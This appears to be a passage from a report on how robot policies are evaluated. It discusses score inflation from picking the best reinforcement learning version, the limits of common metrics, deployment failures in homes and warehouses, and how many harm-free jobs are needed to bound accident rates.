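Reinforcement learning also produces many versions of a policy, and if developers pick the one with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate its true success rate. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 100 trials, the best will score about 86% on average. Developers can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of scenes and reporting its score on another.

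### Weeks of use and untrained people

The common measures each cover part of what an owner cares about.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Whether the robot reached the required result | How it got there and how bad its failures were |
| Successes per hour | Speed and reliability together | Whether the owner would accept more failures for more speed |
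| Blind preference | Qualities an evaluator notices, such as confidence | The views of people who live with the robot |
| Safety violations | Events that someone listed or an operator stopped | Rare accidents and harms that nobody listed |

Preferences can capture differences that progress scores miss. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster. ASIMOV extends evaluation to a robot's decisions about danger, but it also relies on prepared situations.

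Almost all of these tests begin with a fresh scene, but in a home nobody resets the kitchen after a failure. If the robot spills soup, it has to do its next task with a wet floor. A robot that does 20 jobs a day with a 95% success rate will fail about 30 times a month, and its owner has to deal with each failure.

Deployed robots also meet conditions that their developers didn't think to test. Understanding Robots gives three examples. A walking robot from Fauna Robotics tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Fetch Robotics had assumed in simulation that warehouse workers would always go to the nearest robot, and its algorithms performed much worse when the workers didn't. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. A short test with a new robot and a trained operator would probably have missed all three problems.

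Of the studies from 2026, *RoboColosseum* comes closest to a large field study, since its robots worked in ordinary buildings for 41 days. But paid operators chose feasible tasks, reset the scenes and stopped risky runs, so the study doesn't measure how well one robot performs in the same household over several weeks. There appears to be no comparable public record of a robot running a learned policy in a home with untrained people.

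Such a study would have to be long to provide useful evidence about serious accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than one job in 1,000 takes about 3,000 jobs without any harm. At 20 jobs a day, that is 150 days for one robot or 15 days for ten. If the developer retrains the policy during that time, the earlier jobs no longer count as direct evidence about the retrained policy.
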